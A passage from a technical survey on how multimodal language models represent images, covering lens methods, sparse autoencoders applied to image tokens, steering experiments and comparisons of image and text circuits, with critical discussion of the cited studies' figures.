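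Evidence that vision and language models converge also depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested 204 pairs of vision and language models. Scores on one common measure, CKA, which compares all the pairwise similarities at once, rose with model size. Correcting for chance similarity weakened the evidence for convergence on this global measure, but the models' representations still shared close neighbours. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers only language models, found a CKA of 0.864 between models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones, so a high score can come from a shared architecture.

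Even strong convergence between vision and language models would only partly explain how image tokens come to resemble word representations. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* compares one vector per image with the average of a caption's token vectors, as tests of this kind usually do, whereas a projector has to convert individual patch vectors into inputs the first layer of a language model can use. The BEIT results also suggest that an encoder trained without language shares only part of the necessary structure.

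*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) proposes that, within a single model, inputs in different languages and modalities start with separate representations and move into a shared space in the middle layers, where similar meanings have similar vectors. The name comes from a neuroscience theory in which a central hub combines information from the senses. The paper reports this pattern for text in several languages and similar behaviour when LLaVA processes images. If the hypothesis is right, image tokens should resemble words most clearly in the middle layers, which researchers can check by reading the tokens at each layer.

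### Reading an image token as words

The oldest method is the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies the final residual stream by an output matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector $h$ from an earlier layer:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_{\text{out}}\,h)$$

The most probable tokens serve as a description of $h$. The embedding lens instead finds the input vectors with the highest cosine similarity to $h$, much as Schwettmann and colleagues did.

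Both methods compare image tokens at every layer with vectors from one end of the network. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue that it is better to compare them with vectors for words in context, taken from inside the language model. They ran about 3 million short image descriptions through each language model and stored token vectors from eight layers. For each image token, their method finds the stored vectors from any of those layers with the highest cosine similarity. A patch of a church tower might match the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

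They tested the three methods on 15 models. Nine combined a frozen language model with a frozen image encoder through a newly trained projector, and six were existing models such as LLaVA-1.5. For each image token tested, GPT-5 received the image with the relevant region marked and the method's top five words, and judged whether any of the words fitted the region. Averaged over models and layers, it judged 68% of image tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with the embedding lens and 24% with the logit lens.

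The judge's standard was lenient, because a word could count even if it was only conceptually related to the region or described something elsewhere in the picture. The judge agreed fairly well with people (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). All the stored vectors come from descriptions of photographs, so LatentLens probably finds a fitting word by chance more often than a method that searches the whole vocabulary. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of descriptions may influence the results.

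The averages combine models with very different results. With LatentLens, 86% of tokens were interpretable in Molmo-7B-D and 55% to 62% in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B, but only 33% to 35% in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. This contradicts the abstract's claim that most image tokens are interpretable in every model.

In a picture of written text, LatentLens matched one image token to "couch", the word at that place in the picture, while the logit lens gave "potato". The methods can disagree because the logit lens uses the output matrix, which is meant to predict the next token, and can therefore return what would come after a word instead of what the vector represents. For most of the nine new models, the logit lens also found few interpretable tokens in early layers and many more near the final layer.

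LatentLens found interpretable image tokens even at the language model's input. These tokens were often closest to text vectors from the model's middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, a pattern Krojer and colleagues call the "Mid-Layer Leap". The pattern also appeared in all six existing models. Replacing the projector with a single matrix made little difference to how many tokens were interpretable. These results suggest that the projector can produce vectors that already resemble words in context, without the early layers first having to combine word fragments into meanings.

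That would explain why Schwettmann and colleagues found nothing recognisable at the input, since they compared image tokens with words out of context. But Krojer and colleagues did not test BEIT with GPT-J. They also didn't test whether the matching words affect the model's answers, so their evidence is only about similar directions.

### Passing image tokens through a text SAE

Researchers can also interpret image tokens using an SAE trained on text. Its latents already have descriptions, so if an image token activates a latent described as "dogs", researchers do not have to name a new visual latent. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, used this method after connecting CLIP to Gemma-2-2B with a single matrix as the projector and keeping both models frozen. Because the language model was frozen, they could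 use the existing Gemma Scope SAEs, which other researchers had trained on it before it was connected to images.

They used three measures at each layer. For $N$ image tokens $x_i$, SAE reconstructions $\hat{x}_i$ and an SAE with $d$ latents, the reconstruction error and sparsity are

$$E=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2,\qquad S=\frac{1}{Nd}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\text{number of latents active on }x_i)$$

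Despite its name, $S$ is higher when more latents are active. If image tokens use the same features as text, both measures should be close to their values on text. For comparison, Venhoff and colleagues wrote text-only versions of the examples, replacing each image with the answer in words.

The other measure, the matching rate, checks whether the latents have the right meaning. It uses the three most active latents for each of 1,000 images, after excluding latents that are active on many images or on a lot of ordinary text. GPT-4o judged whether any of these latents' descriptions strongly matched something in the picture.

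All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Before that, the SAEs used many latents but reconstructed image tokens poorly, and the latents' descriptions rarely matched the picture. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the language model's early layers and only later take on its features. This delay could also cause errors because it leaves the model fewer layers in which to use the information.

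This seems to conflict with LatentLens, which found meaningful matches from the first layer. The difference may arise because each SAE learned only from text vectors at its own layer. If early image tokens resemble text from the middle layers, an SAE for layer 1 will reconstruct them badly even though they carry recognisable meaning. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the two studies used different language models.

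The length of the vectors may also matter. Suppose an SAE fails to reconstruct 20% of each vector's squared length. A text token of length 10 then has a squared error of 20, and an image token of length 30 has a squared error of 180, though the relative error is the same. LatentLens uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so it doesn't have this problem. Length probably isn't the whole explanation, because the matching rate also improved late.

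### VISTA: adding the alignment during training

Kravets and colleagues repeated these measurements with more models and found late alignment in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. At every layer of Llama, image tokens had high reconstruction errors and activated too many latents, and the matching rate was low.

The difference may partly come from the SAEs, since those for Llama came from a separate project, Llama Scope. Krojer and colleagues found most image tokens interpretable in their models built on the closely related Llama 3 8B. Throughout those models, the image tokens stayed closest to text vectors from one particular layer, which could be another reason SAEs for other layers reconstruct them poorly. An image token can therefore fail the SAE test and still have something in common with words.

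The extra loss term that Kravets and colleagues used to make image tokens fit the text SAEs is the SAEs' reconstruction error. Their method, called VISTA, adds it to the usual loss for predicting the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\|\mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l)-e^l\|^2$$

Here $e^l$ is an image token's vector at layer $l$, and $M$ is the set of layers with the extra term, in practice the first five. The encoder, language model and SAEs stay frozen, so training can lower the loss only by changing the projector to produce vectors that help the model answer correctly and that the SAEs can rebuild from text latents. Another approach is to retrain the SAEs on multimodal activations, so that they adapt to the image tokens instead.

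With VISTA, image tokens had the same error and sparsity as text from the first layer, in both Llama and Gemma. The matching rate tripled on average with DINOv2 as the encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model. The rate was 0.63 on ordinary photographs and 0.58 on a set that included sketches, clip art and paintings, so the alignment isn't limited to the kind of image in the training data.

The extra loss raised accuracy on the GQA question-answering test from 41.0% to 51.6% for DINOv2 with Llama, but lowered it from 49.6% to 44.2% for CLIP with Gemma-2-9B.

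Kravets and colleagues also ran their localisation test on two larger language models and a third encoder, I-JEPA, which learns by predicting representations of missing parts of an image. The test measures how often a concept's most active image token lies inside the object's box.

| Language model | CLIP | I-JEPA | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.201 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.261 | 0.770 | 0.913 |
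| Gemma-2-9B | 0.642 | 0.717 | 0.918 |

CLIP's training objective can't fully explain its low scores. The same frozen encoder scored 0.642 with the larger Gemma model, so its patch vectors must retain some information about location. How much of that information the scores reflect also depends on the projector and the language model.

### Removing and replacing objects with text directions

Kravets and colleagues edited objects in 100 COCO photographs to measure how reliably text directions change the model's descriptions. They changed the image tokens inside an object's box, either subtracting the object's text direction to remove it or adding another object's direction to replace it. A language model scored each new description 0 if the edit failed, 1 if it worked but the description included invented details, and 2 if it worked without them. The table gives average scores with Gemma-2-2B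 and, for comparison, two SAEs on CLIP's image encoder.

| Method | Encoder | Remove | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA | DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| Same edits, no SAE loss | DINOv2 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| VISTA | I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Same edits, no SAE loss | I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| VISTA | CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Same edits, no SAE loss | CLIP | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| SAE on whole-image vectors | CLIP | 1.06 | 0.65 |
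| SAE on patch vectors | CLIP | 0.65 | 0.99 |

Kravets and colleagues report that VISTA improves removal by 35% and replacement by 47% over the best vision-only methods. These figures compare VISTA on DINOv2 with SAEs on CLIP, so they combine the effects of the method and the encoder. On CLIP, VISTA did worse than both vision-only SAEs and worse than the same edits without the extra loss.

Removal using VISTA with DINOv2 failed on only 4 of the 100 photographs, but in 49 others the new description contained invented details. For example, after the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt sitting there. Replacement led to invented details in only 28 cases, probably because it gives the language model something definite to describe at the edited positions.

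The method can also change the model's judgements about a scene. The model first answered that a dog was safe to approach, but answered that it was not after Kravets and colleagues added a direction for danger to the dog's image tokens. They give only a few examples, so it's unclear how reliable such edits are.

Kravets and colleagues used an extra loss to train the alignment, so these results don't show that ordinary models represent images this way. In their control without that loss, removal failed on 88 of 100 photographs for DINOv2 with Gemma-2-2B and on all 100 with Llama, which suggests that ordinary models don't.

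The control is not conclusive either. Kravets and colleagues edited only the first three layers in Gemma and the first two in Llama, but Venhoff and colleagues found that Gemma's image tokens take on text features in much later layers. The edits also had a fixed strength, and a fixed push changes a short vector more than a long one. The extra loss may make image tokens shorter, since shorter vectors usually have smaller reconstruction errors. Text directions might therefore work on an ordinary model's image tokens in later layers or at a greater strength. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* reports some success with interventions across modalities in models without this training.

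## Sparse autoencoders inside multimodal language models

Researchers who have named an SAE latent from the text that activates it can show the model a picture of the same concept and check whether the latent activates. Anthropic did this with Claude 3 Sonnet. Other researchers have since applied text-trained SAEs to open models or trained new SAEs on multimodal inputs. Their results depend heavily on which tokens the SAE was trained on.

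### Claude 3 Sonnet's responses to images

Templeton and colleagues trained their three SAEs on text alone, although Claude 3 Sonnet also accepts images. They picked four latents with easily stated meanings (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure) and showed text and images that activated each one weakly or strongly. They also gave image examples for two latents related to insecure code. These are selected examples, so they don't indicate what share of the latents respond to images.

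Templeton and colleagues also searched in the opposite direction, starting from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and ranking latents by activation. To remove latents that were strongly active on many pictures regardless of content, they excluded every latent that was also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. The strongest remaining latent was the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The next two respond to text about places in San Francisco and to San Francisco phone numbers, and the fourth to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails. Although this is a single search, it is stronger evidence than the chosen examples because the bridge latent came first out of millions.

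The latents they excluded may represent something common to all images. They could also be text latents that image tokens activate by accident, because image tokens lie in a region that the SAE's training data didn't cover. Venhoff and colleagues had to exclude similar latents when they applied text SAEs to Gemma.

A text SAE can also miss concepts that the model represents. Claude could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended on how often it appeared in text. The chance passed 50% when the concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of working latents, or about once in 12 million tokens for the largest SAE. Visual details that people seldom write about, such as an unusual texture or camera angle, may have no latent even if Claude represents them.

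Templeton and colleagues tested the effect of the bridge latent with text prompts. When they held the latent at ten times its highest observed activation, Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For images, they showed only that the same latent becomes active.

### Strong and weak activations

Claude 3 Opus checked the names of the four latents by rating about 1,000 text samples for each, from 0 (irrelevant to the name) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations matched the names well, but weaker ones were less specific. For example, the bridge latent is weakly active on other bridges and monuments, and the transport latent is weakly active on instructions about which holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

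Critics object that weak activations are far more common than strong ones. Claude rated the median piece of text that activates the bridge latent as irrelevant to the bridge, so the name describes the latent's strongest activations but not its usual ones. Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that very weak ones probably mean little.

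Both points can be correct. Suppose a latent activates with strength 20 on each of 10 mentions of the bridge and with strength 1 on each of 90 unrelated words. The name fits only 10% of the words, but the mentions of the bridge account for 200 of the total activation of 290, or 69%.

This matters for images because the ratings covered only text. If a photograph activates the latent weakly, at a level where most text samples are irrelevant to the latent's name, the activation is poor evidence that the latent represents the bridge in both images and text. Researchers should therefore check how text samples that activate the latent as strongly as the picture were rated.

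### Drawings made of characters and code

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a preliminary study of drawings in ASCII art and SVG code. The researchers had Claude generate smiley faces in both formats and removed any comments or descriptions that could identify the drawing. They examined SAE latents from a middle layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. One latent was active on the eyes in both kinds of drawing and on prose about eyes in several languages.

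The latent's response depends on what comes before the eye. A lone "@" sign did not activate it, but two "@" signs did after an underscore and some slashes had outlined the top of a head. In SVG, a small circle activated the latent only if the code had already drawn a larger circle for the face. When the researchers moved the eyes to the start, before the rest of the face, the activation disappeared.

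The order matters because a language model's representation of a token can include information only from that token and earlier ones. Its representation of a circle at the start of the code can't include information about the face that follows. With photographs, the image encoder in a model like LLaVA passes information between all the patches before any of them reach the language model.

The researchers found similar behaviour in the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, using an SVG drawing of a dog. Latents for eyes, mouths and noses were active on both the dog and the ASCII face. When the researchers moved the mouth's curves away from the eyes, the mouth latent was most active on the dog's red collar. On a dog drawn by a person, no nose latent was active at first, because the code drew the nose before the eyes. A nose latent became active when they moved the nose after the eyes.

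It is less clear how much the details of a shape matter. Anthropic describes Haiku's eye latent as sensitive to the colour of the circles and the size of the drawing, but later says the latents in both models were resilient to changes in colour and radius. The latents might also reflect programmers' habits more than geometry. People often write the code for a face in a standard order and label its parts, so a model could learn to expect eyes after a large circle without working out where the circles are. The results for the hand-drawn dog make this less likely but don't rule it out.

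To test whether the latents also affect what the model draws, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the SVG code for a smiley face and asked for a similar drawing. Without steering, the model drew another smile. When they subtracted a "say smile" latent, which makes the word "smile" more likely as the next token, it drew a frown. At about half that strength, it drew a straight mouth. Subtracting the same latent also turned the ASCII smile into a frown, and adding a "say cat" latent gave the SVG face ears, whiskers and a muzzle.

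The researchers had found these latents in ordinary sentences about smiles and cats. Their examples therefore show that a latent found in prose can change a drawing in the expected way, though the researchers don't report how often this works. Latents that promote a word worked better for steering than latents that only respond to it.

Claude received all of these drawings as text tokens. The study shows that prose and typed drawings share latents, but it is not direct evidence about photographs or other image input. Researchers with access to the model could render the same SVG faces as images, give them to Claude and check whether the eye latent is still active.

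### Applying a text SAE to LLaVA

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues tested text SAEs on real images in a version of LLaVA built on Gemma-2B, and they call the study work in progress. Other researchers had trained the SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on Gemma-2B before it was connected to an image encoder. Chen and colleagues applied them to the 576 image tokens from each of 10,000 small photographs in CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 categories. They discarded latents that appeared in more than 1,000 photographs.

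For three categories, the table gives the description of the most common latent at each layer and, in brackets, how many of the 100 photographs it appeared in.

| Photographs | Layer 0 | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | recipes and server deployment (30) | a book title, *The Blue Zones* (25) | underwater animals and marine research (88) | ocean animals and their habitats (77) |
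| Skyscrapers | property listings and offices (11) | magnification and inspection (32) | physical structures or buildings (68) | buildings and structures (87) |
| Clouds | possessive pronouns (4) | weather conditions (24) | aerial activities (62) | divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

The descriptions fit the photographs much better in the middle layers than at the start, which agrees with the late alignment that Venhoff and colleagues measured in another Gemma model.

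Some matches seem to depend more on a word than on what the picture shows. At layer 12, a latent described as "cloud computing and infrastructure" appeared for 89 of the 100 photographs of clouds. Perhaps the image tokens resemble the word "cloud" enough to activate latents for its other meanings. The description could also be too narrow, because an automatic labeller would probably choose it if the latent responded to every use of "cloud" but most of its text examples concerned computing. In an SAE trained on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, the top latent for clouds was for the word "cloud" in various contexts. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by measuring the layer 12 latent's activation on sentences about the weather.

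Chen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to identify a photograph's category from its latents. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and averages the results, with a maximum of 1. They report 0.83 for LLaVA, compared with 0.85 for the image encoder alone, 0.75 for a ResNet, and 0.48 for a classifier using only the end-of-image token. Latents from layer 10 worked better than those from layers 6 or 17.

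They conclude that text SAE features generalise well to images. The classification score is weak evidence for this, because the classifier doesn't use the meanings of the latents. A latent active on 89% of cloud photographs helps identify clouds even if it represents cloud computing. Korznikov and colleagues also found that SAEs with random parts did almost as well as trained ones at predicting labels from a few latents. The classification score does show that the latents preserve information from the image encoder, but the descriptions are better evidence of a connection with text.

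### Organising latents into broader concepts

SAEs trained on multimodal activations can learn latents that a text SAE lacks, but researchers then have to interpret thousands of new latents. In *SAE++*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make this easier by grouping latents into broader concepts, such as putting latents for trucks and jeeps under vehicles.

SAE++ trains two SAEs together. One is an ordinary SAE that reconstructs the model's activations using directions $w_1,\dots,w_n$. The other treats each of these directions as an input and reconstructs it from a smaller set of broader directions:

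$$\mathcal{L}_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(\|w_j-\hat{w}_j\|^2+\lambda_2\,S(w_j)\Big)$$

Here $\hat{w}_j$ is the reconstruction of $w_j$, and $S$ is a sparsity penalty. This is possible because a decoder direction has as many dimensions as an activation vector. If the directions for trucks and jeeps use the same broader direction, they belong to the same group.

To measure whether a group makes sense, Zhao and colleagues computed a vector $R_j$ for each latent by averaging the embeddings of the images that activate it, giving more weight to stronger activations. The score of a group with $m$ latents is the average cosine between their vectors:

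$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{u<v}\frac{R_u\cdot R_v}{\|R_u\|\,\|R_v\|}$$

SAE++ had the highest average score on each of the four datasets in Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and LLaVA-1.5. In LLaVA-1.5, its averages ranged from 0.780 to 0.971, compared with 0.747 to 0.962 for Matryoshka SAEs, which usually ranked second.

Duplicates also raise the score. If the truck and jeep vectors have a cosine of 0.8, a group containing both scores 0.8, but a group with two copies of the truck latent scores 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not penalise duplicates. In Qwen3-VL, the median score was 1.000 on both ImageNet and COCO, so in at least half of the groups the latents had almost identical average images. One would expect this from duplicated latents, not from distinct members of a category.

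Joint training may encourage duplication, because similar directions are easier to reconstruct from a small set. When Zhao and colleagues stopped the loss for the broader SAE from changing the ordinary SAE, the average score on ImageNet fell from 0.778 to 0.710. The drop could mean that joint training finds better concepts, as they argue, or that it makes latents more alike.

The researchers also steered Qwen3-VL with ten of the groups, using 100 COCO photographs for each. Four language models judged whether the concept appeared in Qwen3-VL's description after the researchers added it, or disappeared after they subtracted it. The table gives average success rates.

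| Steering with | Add a concept | Remove a concept |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Random latents | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| A matching Matryoshka group | 40.9% | 23.6% |
| The best single latent in the group | 59.9% | 34.1% |
| The whole SAE++ group | 71.0% | 40.1% |

The groups clearly affect the output, but a single latent produces most of the effect. Steering a whole group may also change the activations more, which would explain some of its advantage.

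These results are also less relevant to features shared with text than the models' names suggest, because the activations for Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 came from the image encoder, before the language model. Only the LLaVA activations came from inside the language model, at layer 39. The steering results for Qwen3-VL are therefore similar to Pach and colleagues' experiment with the pencil latent, in which changing the visual input changed the description.

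Researchers have also used SAEs to choose training data. According to Zhao and colleagues, the SAE-V method interprets cross-modal features in multimodal language models and uses them to filter data and improve image-text alignment.

### Training on image tokens, text tokens or both

Text SAEs can miss visual concepts, and SAEs trained only on images don't show which of their latents also apply to text. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training an SAE inside the same multimodal language model. They used LLaVA-MORE, which combines CLIP with Llama 3.1 8B, and repeated parts of the work with PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B.

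Batra and colleagues started from SAEs that other researchers had trained on the original language model, and continued training them on activations from 50,000 image-question pairs. They trained versions whose reconstruction error counted only image tokens, only text tokens, or both. They also trained SAEs from random starting values on both kinds of token.

The text-token SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error, and the SAEs with random starting values had the highest. The decoder directions of the text-token SAEs stayed close to those of the original SAEs at every layer. In SAEs trained on image tokens, or on both kinds, the directions moved much further in the early layers but were closer to the originals in deeper ones. This pattern fits other evidence that image tokens in the early layers differ from the text vectors a text SAE has learned to reconstruct.

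LLaVA-MORE's image encoder produces 576 patches, and a short question might have 14 tokens. If an SAE is trained on both image and text tokens, text then makes up only 2.4% of the positions, and image tokens largely determine what the SAE learns. This probably explains why the SAEs trained on both resembled those trained on image tokens alone.

The text-token SAEs may reconstruct image tokens poorly despite their low error on text tokens. Text tokens were already close to what the original SAEs had learned, so training had less to change.

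Text tokens can still carry visual information. In LLaVA-MORE, the question comes after the image, so attention layers can copy information from image tokens into the question's tokens. When the model processes "Is the cup left of the plate?", the vectors for those words may include the cup's position in the image. An SAE trained on image tokens might find a latent for the cup's handle or the plate's rim, while one trained on text tokens might find a latent for the relation "left of". Neither result would show that the model lacks the other concept.

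Batra and colleagues chose the text-token SAEs so they could compare each latent with its original in the language model. This comparison requires a latent, such as latent 500, to represent roughly the same concept before and after training, which is more plausible if its direction has moved only a little. The choice is better suited to studying how multimodal training changes the language model than to cataloguing what image tokens represent.

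### Finding latents that multimodal training changed

Batra and colleagues used model diffing, which compares the internals of two related models. For each latent, they measured the cosine similarity between its decoder directions in the original and retrained SAEs. They kept latents that were in the lowest 25% by this measure and were active enough when the model processed images with questions. This left about 5% of the latents in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5.

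Some of the movement that Batra and colleagues attribute to multimodal training could be random variation. Their rule selects the quarter of latents with the lowest cosines, so it will always select some, however little they have moved. In PaliGemma 2, the cut-off was a cosine of 0.881, or an angle of about 28 degrees. When they retrained SAEs for eight of the model's layers with another seed, a latent's two directions had an average cosine of 0.93, and about 16% of latents fell below 0.9. The ten latents they emphasise are more reliable, with an average cosine of 0.98 between seeds.

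They then looked for latents connected with a particular task, such as spatial reasoning. A latent had to be active on a share of tokens at least 5 percentage points higher for spatial questions than for general ones, with an odds ratio of at least 3. For example, a latent active on 12% of tokens in spatial questions and 3% in general ones passes, because the gap is 9 points and the odds ratio is

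$$\frac{0.12/0.88}{0.03/0.97}=4.4$$

Such a latent might respond only to words like "left" in the question. To rule this out, Batra and colleagues replaced the question with neutral prompts, such as "Describe how the items are arranged," and kept the latents that stayed active. This prompt avoids the original wording but still asks about spatial arrangement, so it cannot fully separate a response to the picture from a response to the request. They also changed the image while keeping the text fixed, and the latents' average activation fell, which is better evidence that the picture matters.

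### Removing the latents' directions

To test whether the model uses a latent, Batra and colleagues removed its direction from the text tokens at every layer. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they replaced each vector $y$ with

$$y-(y\cdot v)\,v$$

which leaves nothing along $v$. They did not change the image tokens. They measured the effect on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations and on general questions about images. The table compares rules for choosing latents in PaliGemma 2, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

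| Rule for choosing latents | Spatial questions | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| More active on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
| Also active under neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| More active on spatial questions and changed by training | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All the criteria | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Latents chosen only because they were more active on spatial questions mattered for answering questions about images in general. Latents that met the full set of criteria had a much more specific effect. Average drops for the top latents were similar in the other models, at 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE and 14.6 in InternVL3.5.

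Removing a typical latent would probably cause smaller drops than these, because Batra and colleagues ranked the latents by how much their removal lowered accuracy and reported the top ones. They also tested each latent on questions related to the images that activated it most. Their safety experiment gives an idea of how much the ranking matters. Removing the top latent in each of six categories of harmful request reduced the success rate of attacks on PaliGemma 2 by 18 to 28 points, but the average reduction over all 1,061 candidates was 9.7 points. For some candidates, the model's output collapsed instead of becoming a refusal.

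Batra and colleagues argue that ordinary SAE training would have missed the useful latents. In LLaVA-MORE, they trained an SAE from random starting values and chose its top ten latents by odds ratio. All ten came from one early layer and were active on every spatial example, and removing them had almost no effect. But they could not compare these latents with earlier versions, so they chose them by activity alone, which also worked badly with their own SAEs. They also say they trained their randomly initialised SAEs on all tokens, not just text. The failure could therefore come from the starting values, the selection rule or the choice of tokens.

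To test when the spatial latents became important, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, which accepted images but had not been instruction-tuned. The average drop was 3.2 points, compared with 12.3 in the tuned version. They conclude that later training introduced or strengthened these features. Some difference is expected anyway, because they had selected the latents for their effect on the tuned version.

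They also tried to improve spatial reasoning by steering. For a baseline, they computed a direction without an SAE by subtracting the model's average activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. Adding this direction at one layer of PaliGemma 2 raised accuracy by 9.0 points on average. Adding such directions at several layers raised it by 10.8 points, and including the SAE latent's direction brought the gain to 12.6 points. The latent's direction therefore contributed 1.8 points, though they also used the SAEs to choose the layers.

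## Whether images and text are processed by the same circuits

If a latent is active both on a picture of three cups and on the words "cup cup cup", the model may represent the number three similarly in both cases but still count in different ways. One set of attention heads could count objects in the image tokens and another could count repeated words, with both writing the result along the same direction. To compare the computations, researchers have to find the circuit for each task, which is the subset of the model's components and connections that carries it out.

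### How researchers find a circuit

Activation patching tests whether a component matters by replacing its activation with the one it has on a different input. Researchers start with two similar prompts that have different answers, such as a list containing two trees and a list containing three. They run the model on the second prompt, called the counterfactual, and store the model's activations. They then run the first prompt, but replace one component's activation with the stored one. If the model's preference for "2" over "3" drops, the component matters for the count. A component that only processes the wording of the question has much the same activation on both prompts, so patching it changes little.

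The usual measure of preference is the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD}$, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual one. Patching every component separately would take too long, so Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, estimated the effects. For a component $u$ with activation $a_u$ on the prompt and $a'_u$ on the counterfactual, the estimate is

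$$E(u)=\left|(a'_u-a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}_i}{\partial a_u}\right|$$

The derivative measures how fast the logit difference changes with the component's activation. The researchers averaged it over five inputs interpolated between the counterfactual and the prompt. If a neuron's activation is 0.5 on the prompt and 2 on the counterfactual, and the average derivative is −0.4, the estimated effect is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

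The highest-scoring components may still not be enough to do the task. To test this, researchers give every component outside the circuit its counterfactual activation and measure the logit difference that remains, $\mathrm{LD}_C$. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F=\frac{\mathrm{LD}_C-\mathrm{LD}_\varnothing}{\mathrm{LD}-\mathrm{LD}_\varnothing}$$

where $\mathrm{LD}$ comes from the intact model and $\mathrm{LD}_\varnothing$ from the model with every component patched. Suppose the intact model has a logit difference of 5. With everything patched it favours the counterfactual answer, at −4, and with only the circuit left alone it reaches 3.2. The faithfulness is then 7.2/9 = 0.8. Nikankin and colleagues used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%.

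### Five tasks in text and in images

Nikankin and colleagues wrote text and image versions of five tasks and found circuits for them in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy.

| Task | Text version | Image version | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | a list of objects | a picture of the objects | 89.3% | 73.4% |
| Arithmetic | a typed calculation | a picture of a written calculation | 99.0% | 87.5% |
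| Colour ordering | a description of four objects in a row | a picture of the scene | 76.1% | 46.0% |
| Factual recall | the name of a person or landmark | a photograph | 80.7% | 66.5% |
| Sentiment | a description of a scene | a picture of the scene | 98.7% | 92.6% |

Models did better on the text version in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. In the other two, Pixtral counted and ordered more accurately from images.

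The researchers divided each prompt into the data (the list or picture), the question, and the final position, where the model produces its answer. Each component was an attention head or MLP neuron at a particular position. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, then rescaled it so that random circuits of the same sizes score 0 and identical circuits score 1.

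The average overlap between the circuits was close to zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the final position. Nikankin and colleagues report an overall overlap of 18% and conclude that the circuits are largely separate. The low overlap for the data is unsurprising, since image tokens and words are very different inputs. The 12% overlap for the question is more surprising because its words are the same in both versions.

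These figures probably understate how much the circuits have in common. On average, text circuits contained 7% of the model's components and image circuits 15%. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, the overlap would be only 7/15 (47%), or about 44% after rescaling. If the sizes differ as much at the final position, 38% is close to the maximum.

Circuit searches also give inconsistent results. In text-only language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that only a small fraction of individual neurons recur across examples of the same task. Two text circuits for counting, found from different prompts, might therefore overlap by much less than 100%. Nikankin and colleagues didn't use the overlap between two such circuits as their upper limit, so their figures combine differences between modalities with variation that also occurs within a single modality.

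### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Different components can perform the same function, so Nikankin and colleagues also tested whether parts of the two circuits were interchangeable. For example, they ran a text prompt using the text circuit's components for the data and the final position, but the image circuit's components for the question. They measured faithfulness on a scale where random components score 0 and the original circuit scores 1.

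Swapping the question components or the final-position components had little effect, but swapping the data components made faithfulness as low as with random components. So the image circuit's question components also work for text, even though few of them belong to the text circuit. The model may have many components that can do this job, and the search may find different ones each time.

### Feeding later image tokens back into earlier layers

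The circuits differed mainly in how they processed the data, so Nikankin and colleagues compared the data tokens directly. They matched each image token with the most similar token in the text version at the same layer. The similarity rose with depth, which is consistent with the late alignment found using text SAEs. But much of the increase came after information from the image had reached the question tokens.

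They tried to fix this with back-patching, which *Hopping Too Late* (2024) had used on text questions that require two steps of recall. They ran the model once and stored the image tokens' vectors from a later layer. On a second run, they inserted these vectors at an earlier layer, so that the question tokens could attend to the more text-like versions from that layer on. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text.

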